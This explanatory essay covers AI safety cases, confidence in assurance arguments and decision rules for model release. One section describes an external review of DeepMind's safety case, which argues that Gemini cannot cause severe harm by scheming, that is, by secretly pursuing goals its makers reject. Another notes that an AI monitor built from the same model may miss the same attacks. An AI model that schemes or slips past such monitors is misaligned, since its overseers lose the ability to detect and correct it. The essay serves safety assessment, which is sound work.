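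- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a past emergency in which the company took a week.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because nobody kept proper records of the drill.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks its link to the claim. The drill may have gone well only because no revenue was at stake.

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds an argument with no logical gaps between the evidence and the top claim. Reviewers then search for defeaters, and the developer must either refute each one or change the system or the argument. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts and assesses the risk each one poses. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires developers to eliminate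 all but the negligible doubts.

An unresolved defeater leaves its claim and every claim above it unsupported. The aim is an argument so well tested that no credible new information would change the decision. Assessors calculate probabilities only after the argument meets this standard, so that they don't overlook a broken argument because the number is high.

### An attempt to calculate confidence

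Barrett and colleagues filled in the part of the template about new kinds of attack with hypothetical details. The developer claims that it could detect a new AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The calculation has seven parts: the evidence for each step, a side claim about each piece of evidence, and another side claim that no time is lost between steps.

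The team gave these parts invented probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. If the parts are independent, confidence in the seven-day claim is the product of these probabilities, which is only 0.17. A more cautious method adds up the probabilities that each part is false. Here they total 1.5, and since no probability can exceed 1, the method guarantees no minimum level of confidence in the claim. To reach 95 percent confidence by either method, each part would need about 99.3 percent, and these seven parts are a small piece of a full safety case. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3 percent sure that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day.

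The team also looked for a repeatable way to obtain such probabilities. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds and sees a summary of the answers after each round. Lacking human experts, Barrett and colleagues formed a panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as macroeconomist or futurist. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. Copies that changed their answers least between rounds received the most weight.

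The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus on 100 of the site's questions, even though the questions were posted after the model's training data ended and the humans could use months of later news. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and good calibration does not require much insight. If 40 percent of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40 percent every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

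The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the template would hold. Seven estimates fell between 62 and 73 percent, including 67 percent for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. When the team repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues value this consistency, which shows that another team could reproduce the figures. But copies of one model share its errors, so their estimates can match and still be wrong. Defeaters such as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" are also too vague for any later event to confirm or refute.

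The calculation was more useful for comparisons. In the seven-day example, resolving the doubt about detection would raise the overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the one about shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. A developer with limited time might therefore start with detection. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are suitable for such "what if" questions but not as an absolute measure of confidence. They think a detailed shared understanding between developer and regulator is a more realistic goal. Of 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

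### When a review lowers the figures

Suppose a safety case rests on five claims, all of which must be true, and the developer is 95 percent sure of each. A reviewer then finds enough problems to lower each figure to 80 percent.

| Confidence in each claim | All five true, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% | 80% |

The lowest figure applies if no two claims ever fail together, so that the five doubts add up. The highest applies if they fail only together. If nobody knows how the claims depend on one another, any figure between the two is possible. The review has therefore widened the range from 20 points to 80.

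The review did not change how dangerous the model is. If the reviewer is right, the developer's original 77 percent was too high. The developer's track record could test this. If about 80 percent of the claims it rated at 95 percent in earlier cases turned out to be true, the lower figure would be accurate. But AI developers have published too few safety cases for this check.

A reviewer can also be too harsh. Barrett and colleagues recommend reviewers who try to defeat the argument, as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer, and expect the two sides' biases to largely cancel out. But the biases may not be equally strong, so the developer should have a chance to answer each objection before anyone accepts the 80 percent figure.

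The overall confidence also depends on how finely the developer divides the argument. Ten independent claims, each held at 95 percent confidence, give about 60 percent overall, and each would need about 97.5 percent to match the overall figure for the five original claims. A thorough developer who states more assumptions can therefore end up with a lower figure than a careless one who leaves them unstated.

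Low confidence in an argument does not necessarily mean the risk is high. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest combining the risk if the argument is sound with the risk if it is not, as Ord and his co-authors did for particle accelerators. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1 in 10,000 if all five claims are true and 1 in 100 otherwise. The overall risk then lies between 0.06 and 0.26 percent before the review, and between 0.21 and 1 percent after it. The range is wider and higher, but if the guess of 1 in 100 is right, the risk is no more than 1 percent even with no confidence in the argument.

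Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, because both methods give very low figures for any large argument. They now choose the method according to why the argument has several claims. Multiplying is still right when every step in a chain has to work, as in the seven-day response. If the claims cover separate dangers, the analyst averages the confidences, weighting each by its danger's share of the risk.

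Confidence can rise when two different methods support the same conclusion, but doubt about whether they are independent can cancel the gain. If testing leaves a 5 percent doubt and a separate analysis of the code leaves 10 percent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5 percent, provided the methods are independent. The analyst then multiplies the resulting 99.5 percent by the confidence that the methods really are independent and sufficient. If that is 90 percent, the final figure is about 89.5 percent, lower than the 95 percent from testing alone.

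Averaging is easier to abuse. In an example Bloomfield and Rushby take from the critics Graydon and Holloway, two claims with 95 and 50 percent confidence average 72.5 percent. If the developer splits the stronger claim into ten, each at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because claims should follow the natural divisions between dangers, and because smaller pieces of evidence should earn less confidence. They also say a very weak claim should fail the logical review before anyone calculates an average. These rules are sound for an honest analyst, but a reviewer still has to check that the developer followed them.

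### Ways to report a wide result

A developer left with a range of 0 to 80 percent could make a weaker claim with more confidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing "no unacceptable cyber risk" with a claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. A developer who is only 33 percent sure that a model gives no attacker serious help might be 90 percent sure of such a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to put the probability inside the claim, so that engineers can improve the system to meet it. But a developer could keep weakening the claim until it is easy to prove and no longer answers the question. Regulators can prevent this by deciding which claim they need before they see the evidence.

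Reporting the full range of 0 to 80 percent is the most direct choice. It shows how much depends on links between the claims that nobody has studied, and it can guide research. If reviewers could show that the claims tend to fail together, perhaps because the same overstretched team is responsible for all of them, the bottom of the range would rise to 33 percent. But a developer can truthfully quote the top of the range, and an opponent the bottom. A developer can also give a very wide range to avoid being wrong. It helps to state which assumptions lead to each end.

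A conservative bound gives only the cautious end of the range. Before the review, the developer could have reported at least 75 percent confidence, however the claims were related. The review lowered that bound to zero. The bound would also be zero if confidence in each claim were 60 percent, so a year's work that raised confidence in every claim from 60 to 80 percent would not change the reported figure. The word "conservative" can also mislead, because a bound calculated from five overconfident estimates is itself overconfident. Similarly, the upper bound from a clean run of tests accounts for bad luck but not for unrealistic tests. A cautious figure is most useful when it gives engineers a definite standard to meet, like the earthquake hazard that the Swiss nuclear regulator imposed.

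Of these choices, only adding a safeguard that does not rely on the doubtful claims makes the system safer. Suppose the developer lets only vetted organisations use the model for security work, and is 90 percent sure that this would stop serious misuse whatever the model can do. If the original argument has a 33 percent chance of holding and the two are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.67 × 0.10, or about 93 percent. Even if the argument is worthless, the safeguard gives 90 percent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that combining alternative arguments can increase confidence by reducing the assumptions a case relies on.

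Safeguards also help against attacks that nobody can describe in advance. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for every remaining doubt, which is hardly possible for an unknown kind of attack, so Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience. People usually abuse this argument by counting a safeguard as independent when it isn't. An AI monitor built from the same model may miss the same attacks that the model's safety tests missed. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, two arguments that each give 49 percent confidence give 74 percent together if they are independent. If they may not be, the true figure could be anywhere from 49 to 98 percent.

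Lastly, a developer can limit how long the case remains valid. If a claim has a 3 percent chance of becoming false each month, it has a 94 percent chance of still being true after two months but only 69 percent after a year. The case might expire on a fixed date, when the model gains new tools, or when the model scores above a set level on some test. The developer then doesn't have to defend a forecast about the distant future. Expiry fails if the developer renews the case automatically or chooses conditions that will never occur. It also does little for a model whose weights are public because, as Goemans and colleagues note, nobody can take every copy offline.

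### Why developers may understate their doubts

Developers write their own safety cases and earn money when they release a model. Slight optimism about each claim can greatly change the result. In the five-claim example, rating each claim at 95 percent instead of 80 raises the bottom of the range from 0 to 75 percent. This can happen without anyone lying, since Barrett and colleagues point out that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Testers may also choose tasks that the model happens to do badly.

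Such optimism is hard to detect in published safety cases because developers seldom say how confident they are. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its makers would reject. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests indicated that Gemini had neither.

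*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes a review by six outside reviewers that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it. But they found that DeepMind had not stated how confident it was in the top claim or estimated the risk from the defeaters it had listed. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

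The reviewers disputed DeepMind's premise that a harmful model would need exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both show how much damage a single change can do under ordinary oversight. These examples weaken the premise but don't refute it. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, both incidents were accidents, and a model that meant to cause harm might still have to hide what a change was for.

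The reviewers gave no probabilities either, because the estimates would have been subjective and many of the tests overlapped. Instead, they rated the evidence as "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tests of stealth, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Grading the claims separately showed where confidence dropped, which a single overall rating would have hidden. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release, and if it was only a research exercise, the reviewers may have held it to too high a standard.

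Anthropic's 2026 risk reports also state likelihoods in words, such as "very low". Bloomfield and Rushby use two examples to warn that both words and numbers can mislead. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. A developer could guard against both mistakes by giving a numerical range and explaining in words which claims are weakest.

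Developers could instead count resolved defeaters and report, for example, that they have resolved 18 out of 20. This is easy to understand, but the count doesn't show how serious the other two are, and a developer could improve the score by adding trivial doubts and answering them.

Outside review reduces the incentive problem if reviewers form their own view before reading the developer's. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this and advise reviewers to ask the developer which parts of the case are weakest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors state a level of assurance, much as financial auditors offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. The level describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusion, so a high level could accompany a finding that a company's safeguards are poor. A company that advertised the level without the conclusion would mislead people.

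The DeepMind reviewers worried that the criticism in their paper might discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all. If outsiders punish developers for every doubt they admit, developers learn to leave doubts out. A regulator could change that by requiring every developer to list its safety case's weaknesses and treating a missing list as a reason to refuse approval.

### Objections from safety engineers

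Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write one when a model is ready for release, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. They fear a return to "paper safety", in which people write the case as a formality to approve a decision they have already made.

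They also object that Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. When Barrett and colleagues supplied such an argument, it depended on seven uncertain parts. Leaving it out had made the claim look more certain than it was.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards early, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and name somebody who accepts the remaining risk. In British practice, that person must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the burden of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this principle helps with dangers such as human extinction, where the harm might count as infinite. But no burden is out of proportion to preventing an infinite harm, so someone would still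 have to set a finite limit before developers could release a system under the principle.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and other researchers at the University of York proposed in 2025, goes further in the same direction. Its safety case covers the whole system and the setting in which people use it, and addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. The underlying model's dangerous abilities are one part of the case.

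Early AI safety cases came with modest claims. Goemans and colleagues called their template a proof of concept, focused it on release decisions and expected developers to write cases for earlier decisions too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) offered a similar sketch and said it might not be enough even for near-term systems. AI developers also can't specify in advance everything a model will be able to do, a problem engine designers mostly don't face. Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods from engineering may not transfer to AI, and that it is still unclear which hazards a developer should list.

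Their proposal would nonetheless supply evidence that release tests can't. Evidence that a developer removed dangerous material from the training data still counts even if the model detected the later tests and behaved well only during them. The proposal also adds claims that might be false, such as that the filtering caught everything. A case that covers the whole life of a model may therefore give a wider range at first than one based on release tests alone.

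The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that developers should write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks writing them distorts people's judgement, and that he would rather developers focused on gathering evidence. They reply that a good safety case is a way to gather evidence throughout development. This reply is fair for a company that starts early and lets outsiders challenge the argument. Greenblatt's worry has more force when a company writes the case in the last weeks before a release it has already announced.

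## Decision rules compared on one example

A developer whose safety case supports only a wide range of risk estimates still has to decide whether to release the model. A decision rule selects an option based on the possible outcomes and what is known about their probabilities. The main rules tend to agree when the range is narrow but can lead to different actions when it is wide.

### One release and two ranges

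Suppose a company can release a new model to everyone, release it in stages to a limited group of customers, or delay it. Let p be the chance that a full release would cause a disaster. In millions of dollars, counting harm to the public as well as to the company, the options are worth:

- full release: 25 − 1000p
- staged release: 12 − 200p
- delay: 0

Staged release gives up about half the benefit and removes four-fifths of the expected harm. The first two formulas are equal when p is 1.625 percent. Full release is therefore best below 1.625 percent, staged release is best from there up to 6 percent, and delay is best above 6 percent.

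A first assessment puts p between 0.7 and 1.4 percent. Full release is worth 18 at the low end of that range and 11 at the high end, compared with 10.6 and 9.2 for staged release. Full release is the best option for every value in the range, so the company doesn't need to know which value is right.

A more thorough assessment then gives a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 10 percent, still centred on 1 percent.

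| | Full release | Staged release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if p = 0.1% | 24 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Value if p = 10% | −75 | −8 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 75 | 12.2 | 24 |
| Value at the mean of p | −1.6 | 6.7 | 0 |

Under the expected-value rule, the company chooses the option with the highest average value. Each option's value is linear in p, so only the mean of p matters. Suppose the uncertainty about p is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile is ten times the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or 1.40. The mean is then 1% × exp(1.40² ÷ 2), or about 2.7 percent, and the company should choose staged release. With the narrow range, the mean was about 1 percent, which favoured full release by 15 to 10. An analyst who widened the range but kept the mean at 1 percent would still choose full release.

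Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. The worst cases are −75, −8 and 0, so it chooses delay. With the narrow range they were 11, 9.2 and 0, so it chose full release.

Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one for a given p. If p is 0.1 percent, full release is best, and the regrets for full release, staged release and delay are 0, 12.2 and 24. If p is 10 percent, delay is best, and the regrets are 75, 8 and 0. No value in between gives any option a larger regret, so the maximums are 75, 12.2 and 24, and the rule chooses staged release. With the narrow range, full release had no regret.

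### The reasons behind the three rules

Expected utility replaces money with a measure of how much each outcome matters to the decision-maker. In this example every dollar counts equally, so it gives the same answers as expected value. The main support for expected utility is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that, under this theorem, anyone whose choices meet a set of reasonable consistency requirements must act as though they were maximising expected utility.

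*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave maximin a similar foundation. Its decision-maker has too little information to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected utility. This rule is less cautious than the older one, which judges each option by its worst outcome. If a disaster follows, a full release is worth −975 and a staged release −188, so the older rule would choose delay even with the narrow range, and even if p were one in a billion.

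Minimax regret limits how much the company can lose by choosing wrongly, whatever p turns out to be. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) uses "regret" to mean how far a decision can fall short of the best one. It also reports that when doctors choose between treatments after a balanced randomised trial, minimax regret comes close to picking the treatment with the better average result, whereas maximin ignores the trial data.

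### Ellsberg's problem

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, devised a problem that separates people who accept a single probability for an uncertain event from those who don't. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it matches the bet.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
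| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets helps them equally, so the same person should also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow. One of Savage's requirements is that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them.

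Yet some people, including Savage, kept their choices after Ellsberg explained the conflict. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described such choices as deliberate and orderly. He suggested that people who make them act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without expecting the worst.

Maxmin expected utility fits the common choices. In the worst case, a bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning and a bet on black has none, while a bet on black or yellow has a 2/3 chance and a bet on red or yellow has 1/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace part of Savage's principle with a preference for hedging. Bets on black and on yellow each have a worst-case chance of zero, but a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between them has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow, so the coin toss is better than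 either bet under this rule.

Minimax regret does not match the choices people commonly make. Betting on red instead of black can lower the chance of winning by as much as 1/3, and betting on black instead of red can lower it by the same amount, so the rule is indifferent between them. The second pair of bets also ties. These ties show that the rule does not penalize unknown odds. It favors staged release because that option is never very far from the best one.

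Critics think the common choices are a mistake. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) attribute them to a habit of suspicion that serves people well elsewhere. Somebody who offers a bet at unknown odds may have fixed the odds, but nobody can change the balls in Ellsberg's urn. This explanation of the experiment is plausible, and it also supports caution where the odds do depend on an interested party, as when a developer chooses which tests to put in its own safety case.

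### Rules between the average and the worst case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst values. If w is the weight on the best, full release scores 24w − 75(1 − w) and staged release scores 11.8w − 8(1 − w). Delay scores highest when w is below 0.40, staged release when w is between 0.40 and 0.85, and full release when w is above 0.85. The rule lets a cautious company consider more than the worst case, but the company can't use the evidence about p to determine what w should be.

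Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, make use of the values in between as well. The analyst gives a weight to each possible probability and works out an option's expected utility under each one. A function φ then transforms those figures before the analyst averages them:

score = weighted average of φ(expected utility)

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility. If φ gets flatter as utility rises, a bad possibility lowers the score by more than an equally good one raises it. One such function is φ(x) = −e^(−αx) ÷ α, where a larger α means stronger aversion to unknown odds.

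Suppose p is 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Full release does badly at every level of aversion. The middle column gives the certain sum that would be as good as staged release:

| α | Staged release is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6.0 | Staged release |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | Staged release |
| 0.2 | −1.4 | Delay |
| Without limit | −8 | Delay |

The last row is the maximin answer. Klibanoff and colleagues see the smooth rule's main advantage as separating beliefs from attitudes toward ambiguity. In maxmin expected utility, a wide set of probabilities may reflect poor information, great caution or both. Under the smooth rule, a regulator and a developer could agree on the weights but choose differently because their values of α differ, and both could see that this was the source of their disagreement.

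Analysts of deep uncertainty often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of possibilities. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine several versions. In the one they find most defensible, the decision-maker sets an acceptable level of expected value and picks the option that reaches it under the largest share of the plausible probabilities. They compare this to an election in which voters may approve of several candidates.

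If the company regards 5 as acceptable, full release qualifies when p is at most 2 percent, staged release qualifies when p is at most 3.5 percent, and delay never qualifies, so the rule selects staged release. If the company requires 10, full release qualifies up to 1.5 percent and staged release only up to 1 percent, so the rule selects full release. If the company only wants to avoid a loss, delay always qualifies and the rule selects it. The choice therefore depends heavily on the standard, which the company should set before it sees which option each standard would select.

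The case for the rule is that a policy that looks best under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. But Mogensen and Thorstad note that the methods are too new to have a track record on long-term policy.

### Dependence on the ends of the range

Maximin's choice between delay and staged release depends only on whether the top of the range is above or below 6 percent. An assessor could move the top of the range without new evidence by reporting a different range from the same belief. For example, the same lognormal belief gives a 66 percent range of about 0.26 to 3.8 percent. The worst cases are then −13, 4.4 and 0, so maximin chooses staged release.

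Mogensen and Thorstad object that maxmin and Hurwicz's rule both give extreme probabilities too much influence. They imagine two tax policies that do about equally well if markets work perfectly and about equally badly if markets fail severely, but one does much better under moderate conditions. Hurwicz's rule could still choose the other policy because that policy does slightly better at the extremes.

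Defenders of maxmin can reply that the set of probabilities need not be the published range. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from the decision-maker's own preferences, so someone who considers 10 percent far-fetched may use a smaller one. This defends the theory but doesn't help a company decide which set to use.

The other rules also depend on the ends of the range, though less sharply. If the bottom stays at 0.1 percent, minimax regret favors full release when the top is below about 3.2 percent, staged release up to 18 percent and delay beyond that. Expected value depends on what the analyst assumes about values outside the range. About 40 percent of the 2.7 percent mean comes from values of p above 10 percent, which together have only a 5 percent probability. If the analyst cuts the curve off at both ends of the range, the mean drops to about 1.8 percent, and staged release beats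 full release by only 8.5 to 7.4.

### Paralysis

Some rules for sets of probabilities do not rank the options. One that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss permits an option only if it is best under every plausible probability. With the wide range, it permits none of the company's three options. Another rule permits any option that is best under at least one plausible probability. It permits all three, so neither rule helps the company choose.

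Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule avoid this problem because they give every option a score. Critics of maximin worry about a different kind of paralysis, in which someone who always fears the worst never acts. In the release example, maximin chooses delay only because delay is worth zero whatever happens. Suppose instead that delay could be worth −10, perhaps because a rival would release a less safe model in the meantime. The worst cases are then −75, −8 and −10, and maximin chooses staged release, at −8. A maximin argument for doing nothing therefore has to include the worst case of doing nothing.

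### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people who defend Ellsberg's choices should examine the consequences of those choices. Consider a player who uses maxmin and has bet on black or yellow. Before the player sees the ball, a friend offers to say whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, to let the player switch from black to red. If the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Maxmin now favours red, so the player would switch.

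A player who foresees this knows that listening to the friend means trading a 2/3 chance of winning for the bet on red or yellow, whose worst-case chance is only 1/3. The player would therefore pay the friend to keep quiet.

The company can end up in the same position. Suppose it knows that p is exactly 1 percent, which makes full release worth 15. It is offered a free test that the model has an even chance of passing, but nobody knows how passing relates to danger. The chance of disaster after a pass and the chance after a failure must average 1 percent, so either could be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Either result therefore widens the range, which is called dilation. In the worst case, 2 percent, full release is worth 5 and staged release 8, so under maxmin the company chooses staged release whatever the result. Judged before the test, with p at 1 percent, that plan is worth only 10, so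 the company would pay up to 5 to avoid the test.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that information still has positive value for the player, but the player also wants to commit to a plan and in this example can do so only by not listening. A player who could commit to keeping the original bet would have no reason to silence the friend. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated such a reply. They accept that it makes sense to restrict one's own choices when facing an opponent or an addiction, but argue that the conflict here comes from the player's own way of reasoning, which the player is free to change.

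More generally, Siniscalchi writes that a theory can't simultaneously allow every attitude to unknown odds, make people consider only what is still possible, and make them keep to their plans. Some theorists keep the plans by discarding, after the news arrives, any probabilities that would make the player change them. The player's beliefs then depend on the earlier plan as well as on the facts, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this can make people take account of money they have already spent and can't recover.

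Committing to a plan may not remove the problem in every theory. Li (2015) found that even people who keep to their plans can dislike partial information, under a condition closely related to ambiguity aversion. This objection is serious for safety decisions because a rule that rewards a company for not testing would be dangerous. A company that uses maxmin should at least decide before a test how it will respond to each result, and let outsiders see the result even if it would rather not.

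### Adding an option

Adding a third option can change how the first two rank under minimax regret. Suppose the company could instead spend its money on defences against the danger, worth 500p − 30. This option is worth −29.5 if p is 0.1 percent and 20 if p is 10 percent.

| | Full release | Staged release | Delay | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret among the original three | 75 | 12.2 | 24 | – |
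| Largest regret with defences included | 95 | 28 | 24 | 53.5 |

The company now chooses delay over staged release because of an option it doesn't take. Theorists have recognised this weakness since Savage's first paper on the rule in 1951, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that maxmin avoids it because adding or removing actions never changes how it ranks the others.

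One reply is that the new option is relevant, because it shows how much the company could have gained if the danger is high. *Econometrics For Decision Making* adds that a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. It concludes that dependence on the list of options is not a sound reason to reject the rule. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this dependence to identify when a decision-maker perceives the odds as unknown.

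This dependence on the list of options also has limits. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) bases a version of the rule on the requirement that options that are never strictly best must not change the choice among the others. The defences can affect the choice because they would be the best option if p were 10 percent. Anybody who controls the list could still influence the result by adding an option that would be strictly best in some case, so a regulator who relies on minimax regret needs a say in what goes on the list.

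Robust satisficing has the same weakness if analysts define "acceptable" as close to the best available option, as they often do. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, partly for this reason and partly because an outcome such as the planet becoming uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

### Hidden probabilities

Any rule that counts the "share" of plausible probabilities needs a way to measure that share. An ancestor of robust satisficing, Martin Starr's domain criterion of 1966, picks the option that is best under the most probabilities. For the wide range, its answer depends on the scale:

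| How the analyst divides the range | Full release is best | Staged release is best | Delay is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in p | 15% | 44% | 40% |
| Equal steps in the logarithm of p | 61% | 28% | 11% |

Starr's rule chooses staged release on the first scale and full release on the second. Climate scientists face the same problem of choosing a scale when they decide whether to treat all sensitivity values or all feedback values as equally likely. Starr's rule also depends on how the company describes its options. Suppose the company splits staged release into two nearly identical versions, each best over half of the interval. On the first scale, each version then gets 22 percent, and delay wins with 40 percent. Robust satisficing with a fixed standard avoids this problem because both versions can be acceptable at once.

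In the original release example, robust satisficing doesn't need a scale either. Each option that qualifies does so for every p below some limit, so the option with the highest limit wins however the analyst measures the range. Once the defences are included, the rule does need a scale. At a standard of 5, staged release qualifies when p is below 3.5 percent and the defences qualify when p is above 7 percent, so the analyst has to decide how much each part of the range counts.

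Savage had already pointed out that anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities can average them into a single one. If the weights on the scale are probabilities, the analyst is back to the single figure that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights are not probabilities if no single member of the set is correct, and some philosophers think that incomplete evidence supports only the whole set. But Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, since analysts of deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. Their argument is weaker still when an analyst counts possible futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

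The smooth rule uses such weights explicitly. Using them is easiest to justify if data could eventually reveal which probability is right, a case Denti and Pomatto (2022) study in detail in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*. A disaster that can happen only once will never provide those data. Still, if a company has to weigh one part of the range against another, it is better to publish the weights so that others can dispute them than to leave them implicit in a choice of scale.

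### The value of waiting

The company may be able to learn more before it commits. Suppose the benefits and harms accumulate evenly over ten years, and a study will reveal whether p is 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, with the same weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the company never learned p, its best option would be staged release, worth 6.0. If it knew p today, it would choose full release in the first two cases and delay in the third, for an average of 0.25 × 24 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.25 × 0 = 13.5. Knowing p today is therefore worth 13.5 − 6.0 = 7.5.

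How much of this value the company can get depends on when the study's results arrive and whether the company can undo what it does in the meantime. If it publishes the model's weights, for instance, it can expand the release later but can't withdraw it.

| Plan | Study takes 1 year | Study takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the study, then choose | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Staged release now, with the power to withdraw | 12.7 | 9.7 |
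| Staged release now, with no way back | 10.9 | 8.7 |

If the study takes a year, waiting is better than a staged release that the company can't withdraw. If p turns out to be 10 percent, such a release loses 8 instead of nothing, which makes the average loss 0.25 × 8 = 2. But each year of waiting gives up about 0.8 in benefits that the company would have had in the other two cases. If the study takes more than two and a half years, the lost benefits exceed 2 and even the irreversible release becomes the better choice, although the range for p hasn't changed.

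The ability to withdraw is worth about 1.8 if the study takes one year and 1.0 if it takes five. With that ability, staged release is better than waiting in both cases, because the company collects some benefit and can still respond to the study's result. This advantage depends on the assumption that harm accumulates evenly. If most of the harm came in the first week, the company could withdraw the model only after that harm was done.

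Waiting for the study can be pointless whether the range is narrow or wide. From 0.7 to 1.4 percent, full release is best whatever the study finds, so the company would pay for the delay and gain nothing. Full release is also best throughout the range from 0.01 to 1.5 percent, which spans a factor of 150, and delay is best throughout the range from 7 to 70 percent. Information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision and is likely to arrive in time. Evidence that rules out the highest values of climate sensitivity, for example, may take decades.

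Waiting can also be irreversible. If a rival releases a dangerous model during the year of study, the company may lose the chance to prevent the harm, and the table's value for waiting would be too high.

Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that all these rules start from an existing list of options and outcomes. The company's original list didn't specify whether it could withdraw a staged release. Finding a way to withdraw one would improve its position whether the study took one year or five, and the company could start looking for a way before anyone had narrowed the range.

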